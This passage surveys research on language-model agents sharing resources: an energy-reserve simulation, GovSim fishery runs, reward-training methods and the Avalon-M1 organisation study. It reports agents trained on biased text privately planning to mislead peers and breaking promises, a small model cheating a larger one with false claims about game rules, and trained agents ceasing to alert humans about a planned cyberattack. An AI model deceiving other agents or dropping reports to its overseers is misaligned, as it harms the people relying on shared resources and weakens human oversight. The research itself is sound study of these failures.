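*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) compares language-model agents with an operator and with an equilibrium in the same simulated environment. Four households with solar power share an energy reserve that, like a fish stock, regrows fastest when it is half full. After using their own power, they need 11 kWh a night from the reserve. Four copies of one model played the households for 24 rounds, each told to maintain its own supply throughout the run. The prompt warned that heavy use could reduce later capacity, and the agents could not communicate.

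When the reserve could regrow by at least 11 kWh a round, copies of GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Grok 4.3 all preserved it. When it could regrow by at most 9.17 kWh, they asked for an average of 21% more than that over the first twelve rounds, and the reserve fell below half its capacity between rounds 5 and 7. Averaged over the whole run, the reserve was 39–58% below the half-full level, depending on the model. The agents could have avoided this by switching off some appliances.

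With a discount factor of 0.95, both the operator's plan and the calculated equilibrium kept the reserve at least half full. With 0.90, the equilibrium had a shortfall of 58%, similar to the agents' shortfall. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues conclude that the agents behave like impatient optimisers. But nobody gave the agents a discount factor, and one chosen after the runs can fit many outcomes.

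The benchmark for patient selfish agents has a weakness too. The solver accepted a set of strategies as an equilibrium if no agent could gain more than about 5% by deviating. Joint restraint in the pond would also have passed that test, since an agent gains only 3.4% by abandoning it. The evidence that an operator could have saved the reserve is stronger than the evidence that patient, selfish households would have saved it.

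Agents with individual goals sometimes follow the operator's plan. In the GovSim fishery, five agents share a lake of 100 tons, and whatever they leave doubles by the next month, up to 100 tons. If each agent takes 10 tons a month, the lake refills every time. *Kant-Q* (2026) studied simple learning programs on this fishery. Agents that learned one action for everybody caught 120 tons each over a year, while those that learned separately from a team reward averaged 113 tons and divided the catch unequally.

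Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026), in *Social Priors*, ran the fishery with copies of Qwen3-32B. Each copy aimed to maximise its own long-term income, and the agents could talk after each month's catch. All five groups of unmodified copies kept the fishery going for the full 12 months. The agents remembered past catches, so their restraint may also have been an equilibrium in which each expected the others to react if it took more, as in the pond with threats.

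The researchers then trained some copies on invented articles and reports describing AI chatbot users as people who mostly exploit others, and other copies on text describing users as people who mostly want to help others. Each agent still had the same fishing goal.

| Group of five | Runs that lasted 12 months | Average months |
|---|---|---|
| Five unmodified | 5 of 5 | 12.0 |
| Four unmodified, one prosocial | 14 of 15 | 11.7 |
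| Four unmodified, one antisocial | 0 of 15 | 3.7 |
| Five prosocial | 6 of 15 | 9.3 |
| Five antisocial | 0 of 15 | 1.1 |

The single antisocial agent took 23.3 tons on average in the first month, while the others took 10. In every run, its private notes contained a plan to mislead the others, and it broke its promises in 82% of the months after it made them.

In one run the antisocial agent took 30 tons, then about 12, 12 and 15 before the lake collapsed, or about 69 in total. This was not a best response, since ten tons a month for a year would have given it 120. The agent's behaviour could not be predicted from its instructions under either model of control, because training had changed how it responded to them. When the researchers repeated the experiment with another model, OLMo, one antisocial agent had a similar effect, but half of the unmodified groups also collapsed.

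### Training on individual or shared rewards

Reinforcement learning can give agents a numerical reward in place of a vague instruction. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families on three two-player games, rewarding each agent for its own result. Every model learned to play greedily in every game, including those that were more cooperative at first. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, they learned to defect every round, which is the equilibrium of the single-round game.

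The third game, Trust-and-Split, lets the agents talk. In each round both get a private hand of rock, paper or scissors. The player with the winning hand values each of ten coins at 10, and the other values each at 1. They exchange messages, then each claims some coins, and the game divides the coins in proportion to the claims if they total more than ten. An operator would give all ten coins to the player with the winning hand, for an average of 50 per agent. If both always claim everything, each gets five coins and averages 27.5.

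Piche and colleagues trained one set of agents on their own rewards, a second on the sum of both rewards, and a third with Advantage Alignment, the method that Duque and colleagues used in their climate simulation. It changes how strongly learning reinforces agent 1's action at step $t$. Ordinary training uses the advantage $A^1_t$, which measures how much better the action turned out for agent 1 than its average. Advantage Alignment uses

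$$A^1_t + \beta\gamma\, A^2_t \sum_{k<t}\gamma^{\,t-k}A^1_k,$$

where $A^2_t$ is the same quantity for agent 2 and $\beta$ sets the strength of the extra term. If things have recently gone well for agent 1, the sum is positive, and actions that help agent 2 get reinforced. If they have gone badly, the sign flips. The agent thus learns to return good treatment and to punish bad treatment.

| Pair in Trust-and-Split | First agent's average | Second agent's average |
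|---|---|---|
| Own reward, own reward | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Summed reward, summed reward | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Summed reward, own reward | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment, Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment, own reward | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment, summed reward | 44.9 | 37.1 |

Training on the sum of rewards almost exactly reproduces the operator's plan, but only when both agents are trained this way. A cooperative agent paired with a greedy one does worse than a second greedy agent would. Advantage Alignment closes about 63% of the gap between greedy play and the operator's plan, and loses little to a greedy partner. A new agent trained for its own reward against a fixed Advantage Alignment agent learned to cooperate. A small Qwen model trained the same way against the much larger GPT-OSS-120B learned to cheat. For example, it claimed that scissors beat rock,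 and the larger model accepted the claim.

The remedy is still unreliable. Two of eight training runs ended in greedy play. All three runs with OLMo, a model outside the Qwen family, broke down into malformed text. The method also needs access to both agents' rewards during training, which rival companies may be unwilling to share.

Training on a group reward may not carry over to new games. Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, trained a 120-billion-parameter model as an organisation of up to nine copies with one shared reward. They then tested versions from different stages of training in games with individual payoffs. In one, a stag hunt, eight agents each choose between a sure payoff and a larger one that they get only if at least six choose it. Both outcomes are equilibria, and the larger is the operator's plan. The share of agents choosing the larger payoff fell from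 98% to 56% over training. The language of the agents' reasoning did not become more selfish, but a larger share of it concerned the risk that others would not join, which also led the two learners in the A, B, C game to settle on C.

In a public goods game, agents gave on average 49% of what they could early in training, 81% at the peak and 51% at the end, but in a shared fishery they kept close to the sustainable catch throughout. The shared reward also left out people outside the organisation. In a test where other agents planned a cyberattack, Avalon's agents refused to take part at every stage, but the share of runs in which one of them alerted the humans in charge fell from 77% to 0%. Zarov and colleagues suggest this happened because training never rewarded reports to outsiders, but they did not test this.

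### Limits of small games and fixed strategies

Most of these games leave out the ways real groups protect a shared resource. Willis and colleagues' programs could not negotiate, identify defectors or punish them. When Zarov and colleagues added a round of punishment to their public goods game, contributions stayed at 94–97% throughout training. The near-total collapse in groups of 64 therefore applies to assistants without such protections, and is weak evidence about a service that can block heavy users.

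A program written once can react to what others do, but only in ways its author foresaw. Real assistants can reconsider in the middle of a task, and users can rewrite their instructions. However, a developer can read fixed programs and reject the dangerous ones before release. The tests also relied mainly on small, cheap models, often with little or no reasoning. Stronger models may not make the same mistakes, such as paying into a pool that is already full, but the incentive to defect in a large group would remain.

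Even the distinction between selfish and collective agents depends on wording. Willis and colleagues used "altruistic", "benevolent", "prosocial" and "collective" as synonyms for the group objective. In the common-pool game, all three models wrote programs for "collective" that behaved more like their selfish programs than like their programs for the other three words.
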